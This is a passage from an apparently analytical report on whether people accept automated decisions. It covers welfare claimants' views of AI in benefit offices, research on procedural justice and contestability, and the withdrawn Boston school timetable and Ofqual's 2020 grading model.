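The other half of the participants in each country answered as if they belonged to the opposite group. In the UK, they earned an extra £0.03 for every answer within five points of that group's real average. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 points in the UK. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the US, but their error of 0.9 points in the UK was not significantly different from zero.

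These errors are easier to interpret next to the real difference between the groups. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference that each group seems to have expected:

| Non-claimants' willingness minus claimants' | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Difference that non-claimants expected | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Difference that claimants expected | 1.1 | 4.8 |

American non-claimants expected claimants to think almost exactly like them. British non-claimants, who had a financial incentive to be accurate, recognised about a quarter of the difference between the two groups' views. Their guesses were not measurably better if they knew a claimant, had claimed another benefit or expected to claim in future. British claimants understood non-claimants' views well, but American claimants largely assumed that non-claimants agreed with them. The UK study therefore provides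 much stronger evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them.

The guesses also help address a weakness in the design. When participants answered from their own point of view, claimants read that they were applying for a benefit themselves, while non-claimants read that somebody else in their city was applying. The wording alone might have made claimants more cautious. But American non-claimants gave nearly the same answers when they imagined applying themselves as when they judged a stranger's application, so the wording probably does not explain much of the difference between the groups.

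This result is also a reason for caution about studies that ask people to imagine a personal loss. Imagining a fatal crash changed which car people wanted, but imagining a benefit application barely changed what non-claimants wanted from a welfare office. Perhaps most people find it easier to imagine being killed than waiting for a payment they need for rent.

### Why claimants might be more reluctant

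The third study, which the journal version added, gives only weak support to the idea that claimants object to the AI because they fear being wrongly refused. In December 2024, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, each chose between 30 pairs of AI systems that differed in speed and accuracy. Among those who answered from their own point of view, both claimants and non-claimants cared far more about accuracy than speed. Claimants differed mainly in being less attracted to faster decisions, giving speed about 51% less weight than non-claimants did and accuracy about 9% less.

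Part of the reason may be that many claimants had already waited for a decision on their own applications. The UK study used a screening question to identify people receiving Universal Credit, so the existing system was already paying its claimants. Faster decisions on new applications offer them little, and a new system could put their payments at risk. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants fail to recognise. Whatever the reason, their reluctance is not a reaction to an unfavourable verdict from an automated system.

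The comparison also cannot show that claiming a benefit makes people more averse to AI. Claimants probably differ from non-claimants in income, health and past dealings with officials, and some may have opposed automated decisions before they made a claim.

The difference between claimants and non-claimants matters to a welfare office that wants to follow public opinion, even if nobody knows its cause. In a population like the US sample, where one person in five is a claimant, the overall average is about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'. An office that based its system on that average would mostly be following people whose applications it does not handle. Asking those people to imagine being claimants would not have corrected this in the US study, because their answers would barely have changed.

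## Research on whether fair procedures make bad outcomes acceptable

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process used to reach a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether it makes people more willing to accept unfavourable decisions. Courts, employers and benefit offices cannot give everyone the result they want. If fair procedures have this effect, these institutions could make unfavourable decisions more acceptable without changing the results.

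### Being heard and being respected

Much of this research goes back to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who in 1975 distinguished two kinds of influence over a decision. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) describes process control as how far people can present their own evidence beforehand, and decision control as a say in the decision itself. A litigant who calls witnesses before a judge has process control but no decision control. Thibaut and Walker argued that people want such influence out of self-interest, because those who can present their evidence expect better results in the long run.

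Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed another reason in 1988. On their account, people care about their standing in a group, and the way an authority treats them is a sign of that standing. A clerk who listens carefully to an applicant shows her that she matters to the group, even if he rejects her application.

The self-interest and respect accounts differ on whether people value a chance to speak that comes too late to affect the decision. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in a 1990 experiment in which students received a target for a work task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, which fits self-interest. But those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did, and respect explains that better than influence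 does.

Gerald Leventhal and colleagues expanded the criteria for a fair procedure to include consistency, accurate information, freedom from the decision-maker's self-interest, ethical standards and opportunities to correct the decision. Later work added clear explanations and courteous treatment. Software can apply a rule consistently to thousands of people, but it is less obvious what would count as software listening to someone.

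### Why procedure matters most to people who lose

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed results from 45 independent samples and found that procedure and outcome usually interact. A fair procedure makes more difference to people with a bad outcome than to people with a good one. These invented scores for willingness to accept a decision, from 0 to 100, show the pattern:

| Outcome | Unfair procedure | Fair procedure |
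|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 30 | 50 |
| Favourable | 80 | 82 |

Here a fair procedure adds 20 points for losers and 2 for winners, narrowing the gap between them from 50 points to 32.

One of the experiments in the review measured behaviour instead of opinions. Jerald Greenberg paid 102 students either fairly or too little for a clerical task, and varied how valid the experimenter's method of setting the pay was and how considerately the experimenter treated them. The students then had a chance to take more money than they were owed. They stole the most when the pay was too low and the procedure was unfair.

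The pattern also appears in layoffs. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994) covers laid-off workers, colleagues who kept their jobs, and employees who knew they would soon have to leave. In all three groups, people who thought the procedure unfair reacted worse the more severe they thought the outcome was. Among those who thought it fair, severity was unrelated to their reactions. The reactions measured were commitment to the employer and, for the laid-off workers, wanting the government to regulate layoffs, so the result does not mean that people who thought the procedure fair didn't mind losing their jobs.

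Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss four explanations for the interaction, all of which assume that people look for reasons when something bad or unexpected happens. Losers ask how the decision was made, which winners seldom do. According to Robert Folger's referent cognitions theory, losers feel resentment when they can easily imagine a better result under a proper procedure. Choi and Chao gave a similar reason for their finding that employees who lost a dispute judged AI fairer than a manager.

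The review gives no combined effect size, because the studies measured things as different as theft, job performance and trust. Its table lists only studies that found the interaction, or its reverse, on at least one major measure, while a footnote names several that found neither. Some of the listed studies ran many tests. One study, of 79 employees whom a supervisor had disciplined, found 5 significant interactions out of a possible 18. Chance alone would produce about one, so the effect is probably real, but the pattern is much less regular than in the invented table.

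The type of procedure matters too. Among 204 employees of a pathology laboratory that had introduced drug testing, having a voice interacted with the severity of the penalty as expected, but having a grievance procedure did not.

*High procedural fairness* describes studies in which people rated themselves instead of the decision or the organisation. In these studies, the interaction between fairness and outcome reverses, and some people who did badly thought less of themselves after a fair procedure than after an unfair one. Self-serving attribution could explain this, because people have less to blame other than themselves when the procedure is fair.

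### Evidence that the outcome matters far more

Political scientists in Sweden doubt that authorities can win much acceptance through fair procedures. Esaiasson and colleagues, in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, ran 28 experiments that varied both the procedure and the result. In most of them, people read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols from local schools. They said which result they wanted, then learned who had decided and what the decision was. In nine others, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to spend on a celebration or donate to Doctors Without Borders, and randomly assigned the procedure each class used to decide. Participants then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

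In one experiment, 312 adults, recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station, read that either a referendum or expert administrators had settled the question of religious symbols. The researchers separated the effects that ran through perceived fairness from those that did not:

- holding a referendum: (0.285 × 0.378) − 0.011 ≈ 0.097
- getting the preferred result: (0.196 × 0.378) + 0.323 ≈ 0.397

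The first number in each line is the effect on perceived fairness, and 0.378 is the link between perceived fairness and acceptance. The last number is the effect on acceptance that perceived fairness does not explain. The size of the standard errors suggests that acceptance was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If so, the referendum would add about 0.6 points on the original seven-point scale, and getting the preferred result would add about 2.4.

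Getting the preferred result significantly increased acceptance in all 27 main experiments, while the procedure did so in only seven. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the outcome as about twice as strong, but that fits only the experiments in which procedure had the strongest effect. In the remaining experiment, a random sample of 1,001 Swedes considered a local ban on begging. Holding a referendum instead of a council vote raised acceptance by a statistically insignificant 0.024, while getting the preferred result raised it by 0.416.

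Another of the experiments tested the effect of voice in school classes where an expert decided about the money. Letting students discuss the options beforehand raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance of the decision by only 0.015, which could easily be chance. Getting the result they wanted raised acceptance by 0.177.

### How both findings can be right

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. In the invented table, a fair procedure adds an average of 11 points across winners and losers, while a favourable outcome adds 41. Outcome therefore matters almost four times as much on average, even though procedure matters a great deal to losers. Esaiasson and colleagues' main estimates also average over winners and losers, so they could understate the effect of a fair procedure on losers.

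Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by a fair procedure. Many of the field studies that Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed asked people how fair they thought the procedure was. But in 25 of the 27 Swedish experiments, people thought the same procedure was fairer when they got what they wanted. A survey can therefore find a strong link between perceived fairness and acceptance partly because winners rate both highly. An authority can influence perceived fairness only indirectly, such as by changing its procedures.

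The studies also differed in the range of procedures they compared. A referendum and a council vote are both respectable ways to decide, whereas some of Greenberg's students had an experimenter who used poor information and treated them coldly. Correcting such insulting treatment may do more to make a bad outcome acceptable than replacing one decent procedure with another.

Esaiasson and colleagues also limit their conclusion to policies that affect many people at once. They leave open whether procedure matters more when the police or a planning authority decides about an individual. Most of Brockner and Wiesenfeld's evidence is about people's own pay, jobs or court cases, so it is a better guide to how someone will react to being refused a benefit.

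Finally, fair procedures may affect people's endorsement of a system more than their acceptance of its decisions. Earlier research summarised by Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that fair outcomes matter more for satisfaction with the result, while fair procedures matter more for opinions of the institution. Esaiasson and colleagues also allow that fair procedures may build trust over time. A refused applicant who gets a proper hearing may therefore be no happier with the refusal but more likely to keep endorsing the system.

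### Algorithms that divide things fairly

Fair division algorithms are among the most impartial procedures on paper. Some guarantee that nobody will value another person's share above their own, but the guarantee depends on the preferences people report. Suppose two flatmates, Mia and Jon, are dividing a bicycle and a desk, and each spreads 100 points over the two. Mia gives the bicycle 60 and the desk 40, while Jon gives them 30 and 70. The algorithm gives Mia the bicycle and Jon the desk, so each gets an item worth more than half of their points.

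If Mia filled in the form in a hurry and really values the bicycle at 45 and the desk at 55, she ends up envying Jon, although the algorithm made no mistake. She might also have wanted Jon to have both because he has just lost his job, but she can't express that in points.

In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) asked people about divisions made by algorithms with proven guarantees. About a third thought the result less than fair (30% for their own result, 36% for the group's). They often objected that the algorithm's assumptions left out other ideas of fairness or the ways people behave towards each other. Turning preferences into numbers also led to errors. In a second experiment, people thought the algorithm's decisions less fair than those a group reached by discussion, though this depended on how much power they had in the group and how much they knew about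 programming.

These objections are more than complaints about losing. Mia can be right that the division is bad for her even if it satisfies the theorem, as the mathematician says. People can also be wrong about how a system works. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) are developing a framework for studying such disagreements. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, they propose that people judge fairness mainly against their own picture of the system, which may be incomplete or inaccurate. If so, explaining the system should help some of them.

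In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested how explanations and control affect perceived fairness in a laboratory study where participants experienced more than one condition. Making the algorithm's standards clear did not by itself increase perceived fairness. Explaining the outcome increased it in some cases and decreased it in others, which makes sense because an explanation can clear up a misunderstanding or reveal something people dislike.

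Letting participants change the division improved perceived fairness throughout. This is decision control in Thibaut and Walker's sense, but it is not purely procedural, because participants could use it to get a division that suited them better. Trying to change the division also taught them that any division has limits. Someone who looks for a better division and finds none may have a good reason to accept the original. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing the fairness ratings of groups that changed the division with those of groups that tried to change it but kept the original.

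A benefit office can't offer applicants this kind of control, because they would award themselves the benefit. The closest alternative is to let them challenge a refusal.

### Explanations, human oversight and the right to contest

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested three common safeguards together. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose application for a bank loan an algorithm had rejected. The researchers randomly varied whether:

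- the bank explained how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result
- a bank employee checked decisions about which the algorithm had low confidence
- Kim could not contest the rejection, could object and add information, or could ask a different person for a new decision
- the loan was for a home or a holiday.

Participants then rated informational fairness, which concerns what the bank told Kim, and procedural fairness, which concerns how it decided. Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness and accounted for 22% of the variation in them, after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. The ability to contest the decision raised ratings of procedural fairness and accounted for 14% of the variation in them, measured the same way. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if it made no difference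 as if it did. These results held whether the loan was for a home or a holiday.

Contestability raised perceived procedural fairness, but oversight did not. The study did not directly test whether contestability raised perceived overall fairness, although people who rated the procedure as fairer also tended to rate overall fairness higher.

Some of the effect is also close to true by definition. Procedural fairness was an average of seven answers, one of which was about whether the decision could be corrected, and contestability had by far its largest effect on that answer. It did less for participants' sense that Kim had a voice or any influence, as these average ratings from −3 to 3 show:

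| Question | No way to contest | Object and add information | New decision by another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Kim express her or his views? | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Could Kim influence the result? | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Even with an appeal, the average participant did not agree that Kim had a voice. The two kinds of appeal, review by a human and a chance to add information, did not differ significantly in their effect on procedural fairness.

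Other evidence on appeals is less encouraging. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and others in which none of several appeal designs made decisions seem fairer. An appeal route also made no significant difference to what British respondents wanted from a welfare office. In Yurrita's own study, participants judged a stranger's rejection. The researchers chose this design to keep people's own results from masking the effect of the safeguards, so the study cannot show whether an appeal would console Kim.

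### Why human oversight helps in some experiments

The null result for oversight is surprising because people often ask for it. In their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants wanted more human involvement. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) also reports a clear effect of oversight, in an experiment on police deployment, school admissions and refugee placement with 1,598 American workers on Mechanical Turk. Participants thought a procedure fairest when a human always made their own analysis alongside the algorithm's, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone and nobody could override it. Decisions by humans alone and decisions in which a human usually relied on the algorithm scored between the two, at about the same level.

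The kind of human oversight may explain part of the difference. In the loan study, an employee saw only the cases the algorithm was unsure about, so no human would have looked at most applicants' files. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, a human made the final decision in every version except the fully automated one. Their study was also much larger, so it was better able to detect a small effect.

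The studies also differed in whether participants knew the outcome. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants did not know the result of any case, so their ratings are closer to endorsement. Yurrita's participants knew that the bank had rejected Kim. Wang and colleagues' participants believed that they themselves had passed or failed, and adding staff to the process likewise made no significant difference to them. Perhaps human oversight reassures people who are considering a system in advance but does little once a refusal has to be explained. Nobody has tested this directly. An experiment would need to describe the same oversight to everyone and ask for a rating before and after the verdict.

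More recent experiments have not settled the matter. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) shifted from studying whether a human takes part to studying how different combinations of decision-makers affect perceived fairness. The outcome still matters when AI decides, since participants in both Esch and colleagues (2026) and Miazek and Bocian (2025) gave higher fairness ratings when the result suited them.

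### When a fair appearance hides a wrong decision

If a better procedure did make people accept more refusals, that would be welcome where the refusals were correct, but some are not. Robert MacCoun, who studies psychology and law, has warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them open to manipulation. An office could write kinder letters and invite comments that nobody reads, and so receive fewer complaints about the same errors.

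The cost is easy to work out for the invented benefit office, which wrongly refuses 50 of its 1,000 applicants. A wrongful refusal costs the applicant 400, or 100 if an appeal corrects it. Suppose that every appeal by a wrongly refused applicant succeeds, and that a kinder letter reduces the number who appeal from 30 to 10:

- with the old letter: (30 × 100) + (20 × 400) = 11,000
- with the kinder letter: (10 × 100) + (40 × 400) = 17,000

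The kinder letter makes the applicants 6,000 worse off in total, though a survey might find them more satisfied. The research on self-esteem points to another harm that is harder to see. Someone who believes a fair process turned her down may conclude she did not deserve the benefit, when in fact the software misread her lease.

One reply is that such an office does not have a fair procedure. Leventhal's criteria include accurate information and a chance to correct the decision, and a comment box that nobody reads provides neither. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, applies this idea to explanations, arguing that researchers should assess them by how well they support people's right to contest a decision, not as ends in themselves. An explanation should therefore also cover why an organisation built and introduced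 the system, since a person may want to challenge that choice as well as her own result. On this view, a good refusal letter might well produce more appeals than a bad one.

Yurrita and other researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking them about public AI systems. Besides information, participants wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. A letter that lists the weights of ten factors meets none of these requests for someone who cannot tell which factor is wrong.

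This reply is sound as a definition of fairness, but it doesn't remove the danger, because an applicant who has only a letter can't easily tell a real hearing from a staged one. Speaking still made the procedure seem fairer to the students whose target was already fixed. Lee and colleagues also found that explaining an algorithm's outcomes reduced its accountability, even when the explanation didn't make the division seem fairer.

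People who lose a decision are hard to persuade, which gives them some protection against accepting a wrong decision because the procedure seemed fair. In a survey experiment and a case study of political decisions, Esaiasson and other researchers found that listening and explaining increased acceptance if people believed that politicians had paid attention, but that those who lost were reluctant to believe it. In the Swedish experiments, fair procedures also added little acceptance, so they cannot lead people to accept many errors. But for the same reason, an honest office cannot expect a fair hearing to reconcile many people to correct refusals.

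An office can check which effect its procedures have by sending different letters to randomly chosen applicants and having independent staff re-examine a sample of the refusals, including those nobody appealed. If a new letter reduces appeals mainly among people the office refused correctly, the letter has helped them understand the decision. If appeals fall just as much among people it refused by mistake, the letter is preventing errors from being corrected.

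## School start times in Boston and exam grades in England

Two public bodies have withdrawn large automated systems soon after people saw their own results. In December 2017, Boston's school district dropped a computer-designed timetable 16 days after the city's school committee approved it. In August 2020, England's exam regulator abandoned a statistical grading model four days after the first results came out. Both bodies had consulted the public, so in both cases people seem to have approved of a system in general and then rejected its verdicts in person. Whether that is what happened depends on who had approved of what, and how much they knew at the time.

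### The timetable that Boston approved

Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve several schools. With staggered starts, three schools that each need ten buses can share the same ten instead of using thirty. But the times suited neither teenagers nor young children. According to the Boston.com article *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*, 73% of secondary students started at or before 8 a.m., which paediatricians consider too early. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4 p.m., and some walked home in the dark.

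Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of MIT won a district competition to improve the buses. One of their algorithms planned the routes. Another searched for start times that would let teenagers begin later and young children get home earlier, share the best times more equally among racial groups, and keep bus costs down. There were 1 followed by 120 zeros possible timetables, and the search took about half an hour. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes the project in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*.

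The chosen timetable was much better than the old one by the district's own measures. The share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27% to 94%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would fall from 33% to 15%. About 54% of students in each major racial group would start between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old timetable, that share was highest among white students, at 39%. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later account of the project, puts the saving at $12 million a year.

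The district had consulted for 18 months, holding 17 meetings and reaching about 10,000 students, relatives and staff. In a survey of thousands of parents and staff, the most popular start times were between 8:00 and 8:30. The school committee approved the plan on 6 December, in what Goodman calls a vote in principle. The committee could judge the plan by its city-wide effects. Families had given their views on start times, but the consultation had not made clear how the changes would affect their own days.

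### What families and civil rights groups objected to

The new timetable would change the hours of 84% of the schools. Seventeen elementary schools would move by two hours or more, and some would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. One mother of three told the Mission Hill Gazette that her family had chosen its school partly for the late start (*BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community*). The children's father worked nights and spent time with them in the morning. Her petition against the plan gathered more than 8,000 signatures.

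The Boston branch of the NAACP, which campaigns for the rights of Black Americans, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice made the broader objection that the new hours would be hardest on poorer families. Parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, and many could neither collect a child at 1:15 or 1:55 nor pay somebody else to do it. After-school care for two children at one YMCA cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

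The district's analysis had found no racial or economic bias in the changes. Both sides could be right, because groups can get equal shares of good start times and still be harmed unequally by bad ones. A 7:15 start might inconvenience a parent who works from home but cause a cleaner to lose her job. The civil rights groups were objecting to how the district measured fairness, and that objection did not depend on having a child at an affected school.

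Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school should have to change its start time by more than an hour from one year to the next. This would have changed the rule for every school rather than exempting one. On 22 December, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable, writing that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

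### Whether Boston's parents changed their minds

There is very little evidence that individual parents went back on an earlier approval. Patrick Banfield, whose son's school was to move from 9:30 to 7:15, told the Mission Hill Gazette that other parents remembered only general survey questions, such as whether they would favour an earlier start. Banfield was angry and was reporting other people's memories, so this is weak evidence about the survey. But a parent could consistently answer yes to such a question and oppose the plan. If she wanted her child to start at 8:30, the old time was an hour too late and the new one would be 75 minutes too early.

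Self-interest probably played a part too. The MIT team noticed that most critics at the school committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, where families had more of the good start times to lose. According to K-12 Dive, Bertsimas later said it is "hard to see the big picture" when a change harms one's own children. But privileged families defending an advantage cannot alone explain the opposition, because the NAACP also objected.

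Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have agreed that the new timetable was better overall if they had understood its aims. He also doubted that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily. He was therefore predicting wider endorsement, but not necessarily acceptance. Goodman thinks too many families might have found the change unacceptable however well the district explained it.

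Hostility to algorithms does not explain the outcome well, although some protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". The district kept the bus routes that the same team had designed by algorithm, which removed nearly 50 buses and saved $3 million to $5 million a year. Unlike the rejected start times, those routes did not require six-year-olds to be at school by 7:15.

### A second attempt in San Francisco

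Delarue and Martin tried again in San Francisco, this time with Zhen Lian of Yale. The city's 133 public schools had as many as 18 different start times, and a new state law barred high schools from starting before 8:30. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, the researchers concluded from Boston that finding the best timetable mattered less than letting people who knew the district explore the possible timetables. They simplified the transport calculations so that each timetable took tens of seconds to produce. Policymakers could then tick their requirements in a spreadsheet and see the best remaining options.

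The process led the district to choose new times by April 2021 and introduce them at all its schools that year, saving more than $5 million annually. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the researchers' own study, calls this the first change of school start times in the United States to come from such optimisation. In 2022, they surveyed about 27,000 parents and staff, and the results suggested that most of those at elementary schools approved of the changes.

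It is harder to say that the process was the reason. The law required San Francisco to change its high school times, whereas Boston had a choice. San Francisco's schools had also been teaching online during the pandemic, so families would have to reorganise their mornings anyway when classrooms reopened. The researchers looked for timetables that were good enough, which may have left room to avoid the most painful changes.

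It is also unclear how much ordinary parents took part. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) lists parents among those who used the tools, but the Darden account mentions only policymakers. *Let's Have a Conversation* also attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded, whereas the later account of the Boston project attributes it to the size of the changes. If the size of the changes was the problem, better consultation might have helped mainly by producing a timetable with smaller changes. That would fit the Swedish experiments, in which the outcomes people received affected their acceptance far more than the procedure did.

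### How Ofqual's model turned rankings into grades

In March 2020, the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. These included GCSEs, which students usually take at 16, and A levels, which decide many university places at 18. The government told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to have grades calculated instead, with a national distribution similar to that of other years. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they judged each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students from strongest to weakest.

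The teachers' grades were optimistic. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) calculates that they would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using their grades unchanged would have penalised students whose teachers had been strict.

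Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives a worked example for a school with 35 students in one A-level subject. The model worked in five stages:

1. It started with the grades of the school's previous students in the subject. Over three years, 42.7% of them had achieved a B or better.
2. It used earlier exam results to compare those students with the current ones. On national patterns, 38.3% of the previous students and 43.7% of the current ones would be expected to get a B or better, so the current group looked stronger.
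3. It adjusted the school's past results for this difference. Only 89% of the current students had earlier results on record, so it applied 89% of the difference: 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) ≈ 47.5%.
4. It handed out grades in the teachers' rank order. Since 47.5% of 35 is 16.6, the top 17 students received a B or better, and the next 11 received a C. The student in last place was left with a U, which is a fail.
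5. It placed each student on a scale of marks, so that the exam boards could shift the grade boundaries and bring the national results into line.

This calculation does not use the grades that teachers had predicted. The student ranked 18th would get a C at the fourth stage even if her teacher had predicted an A, because the school's history allowed only 17 grades of B or better. However, teachers' grades carried more weight in subjects where a school had fewer than 15 students, counting both past and current ones, because such small numbers made the statistics unreliable.

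### Who had backed the model

Ofqual held a public consultation from 15 to 29 April and received 12,623 responses. Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) reports strong support for the aims of standardisation, which means adjusting grades so that they represent the same standard at every school. A smaller majority agreed that relying on schools' past results was likely to be fairest. The students who were waiting for grades were much less enthusiastic:

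| Proposal | All respondents: agree / disagree | Students in Year 11 or above: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Aims of standardisation | 89% / 5% | 83% / 9% |
| Emphasising schools' past results is likely to be fairest | 54% / 33% | 41% / 50% |
| Writing the standardisation approach into the rules | 62% / 11% | 51% / 17% |
| No appeal against teachers' professional judgement | 44% / 41% | 16% / 71% |
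| No challenge to a student's place in the ranking | 50% / 39% | 15% / 78% |

The consultation figures do not show prior support among the general public. People chose whether to respond, about three in ten respondents were teachers replying in a personal capacity, and fewer than 1,000 were students in Year 11 or above. More than 70 identical responses came from people associated with a single school. Ofqual cautioned that the answers were not necessarily representative.

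Some respondents endorsed a rule that would work against them. One teacher wrote that their school would benefit if the model took account of improving results, but agreed that this would be unfair. Others accepted the arrangements as the best available in a bad year. One parent wrote that "inevitably there will be winners and losers", as there are with exams.

Ofqual also had doubts about calculated grades. The House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020) records the evidence its chair, Roger Taylor, gave to MPs on 2 September. He said Ofqual had advised the government to hold exams with social distancing or, failing that, to delay them, with calculated grades as the third option. The Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, chose calculated grades without consulting Ofqual further, and Ofqual then designed the model.

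### The results and the reversal

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered about 40% of the results, according to HuffPost UK's *Gavin Williamson Overruled Advice Not To Cancel Exams, Says Ofqual Chair*. 96.4% of the calculated grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

Scotland had already given up its standardised grades, and Williamson had responded by promising English students an appeal based on their mock exams. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Williamson telephoned that evening to object, and Ofqual took the rules down the same night. By Sunday evening, Ofqual had concluded that only the teachers' grades would work. Its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the official decision to 17 August. Each student received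 the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

Taylor told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept such a system. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, he wrote that it had failed to win confidence even where it was "operating exactly as we had intended it to". By his account, the public rejected a system that worked, though a system can follow its design and still give many people the wrong grade.

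### Whether the results revealed hidden defects

Respondents to the consultation described the model's main weaknesses four months before the results. Teachers warned that excellent students would suffer because of poor results in earlier years. Others pointed out that results at small schools vary greatly from year to year, and that struggling schools might have improved. The exam board AQA warned that misunderstandings about standardisation could lead to low confidence in the grades and even legal action.

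But respondents could not see the finished model, which Ofqual published on the same day as the A-level results. In the consultation, Ofqual had discussed how to identify and adjust teachers' grades that were too generous or too harsh. Someone who supported that might expect her teacher's grade to stand unless it was wrong. For most large groups, the final model used the school's past results instead of the teacher's grade. A student who learned this in August had learned something important about the system, as well as her own grade.

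The aims that 89% of respondents supported could also conflict with the government's instructions. One aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved. Taylor asked MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would get a B in the exam, and the model in effect had to pick those 200 in advance. But an A is the most likely grade for each of the 1,000, so giving them all an A would achieve the aim but produce about 200 more A grades than usual, which the government wanted to avoid.

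The harm to individual students depends on how well teachers' rankings could predict who would miss an A. If the rankings had no predictive value, 160 of the 200 students the model marked down would have got their A in the exam, and 160 of the 800 it left alone would have missed it. The model would have graded 680 students correctly, whereas giving everyone an A would have been correct for 800. Real rankings contain useful information, so the model should have done better than this. But Ofqual's accuracy tests assumed that the rankings were correct, so they could not show how much better. A student could therefore support stable national results and still have good reason to dispute her own B.

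MPs also questioned Taylor about strong students at schools with weak results. One MP said that Ofqual had put them at about 0.2% of young people. Taylor replied that finding them required human judgement, and that Ofqual had been exploring ways to tell them on results day that they probably had a good case for appeal. Ofqual knew about this type of error and planned to correct it after issuing grades, much as the invented benefit office could correct wrongful refusals. A correction some weeks later might have come too late for a student about to lose a university place.

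Whether the model was unfair to poorer students depends on the comparison. The committee's chair cited government figures showing that the model had lowered the share of poorer students with grade C or above by 10.4 percentage points, and the share of better-off students by 8.3. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that at A and A* the reductions were larger for better-off students. Ofqual also found that differences between groups in the final grades had changed little from previous years, so poorer students may have been marked down further from their teachers' predictions without doing worse than similar students in the past. Taylor acknowledged that small classes gave private schools an advantage under the model, but said that standardisation had reduced their advantage overall.

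Many students probably had not approved of the grading method in the first place. Half of the older students who answered in April already disagreed with relying on schools' past results, and more than 70% opposed each of the two limits on appeals in the table. They objected before receiving any verdict, knowing that the decision would be about them. A change of mind is more plausible among parents, since 59% of those who responded had agreed that relying on past results was likely to be fairest. Nobody has matched those answers to the parents' opinions in August.

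### What the two histories cannot settle

The reversal in England is a poor measure of how many people had turned against standardisation. Because students kept the higher of two grades, the change did not directly harm them, and even a firm supporter of the model had reason to welcome it. It did harm others. Taylor said the whole episode had disrupted universities and would affect the following year's candidates, who had to compete with students holding more generous grades. In Boston, withdrawing the timetable harmed the city's teenagers, most of whom went on starting school too early. But they were giving up a benefit they had never experienced, while the families who protested would have lost routines they relied on.

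The number of protesters doesn't measure how many people objected either. Someone whose new start time is 8:30 has little reason to attend a committee meeting, and a student who got the grade she wanted has little reason to march. Officials may also give way to a determined minority, especially when it includes city councillors or when university places depend on a decision within days.

Neither case had a comparison group that received the same verdicts from people. Boston's parents might have been just as angry if a committee had moved the start to 7:15. In England, Taylor thought the model could not overcome students' sense that it was unfair to receive grades for exams they had not taken (Tes, *Ofqual*, 2020). A panel of examiners working from the same school records would have faced that complaint too.

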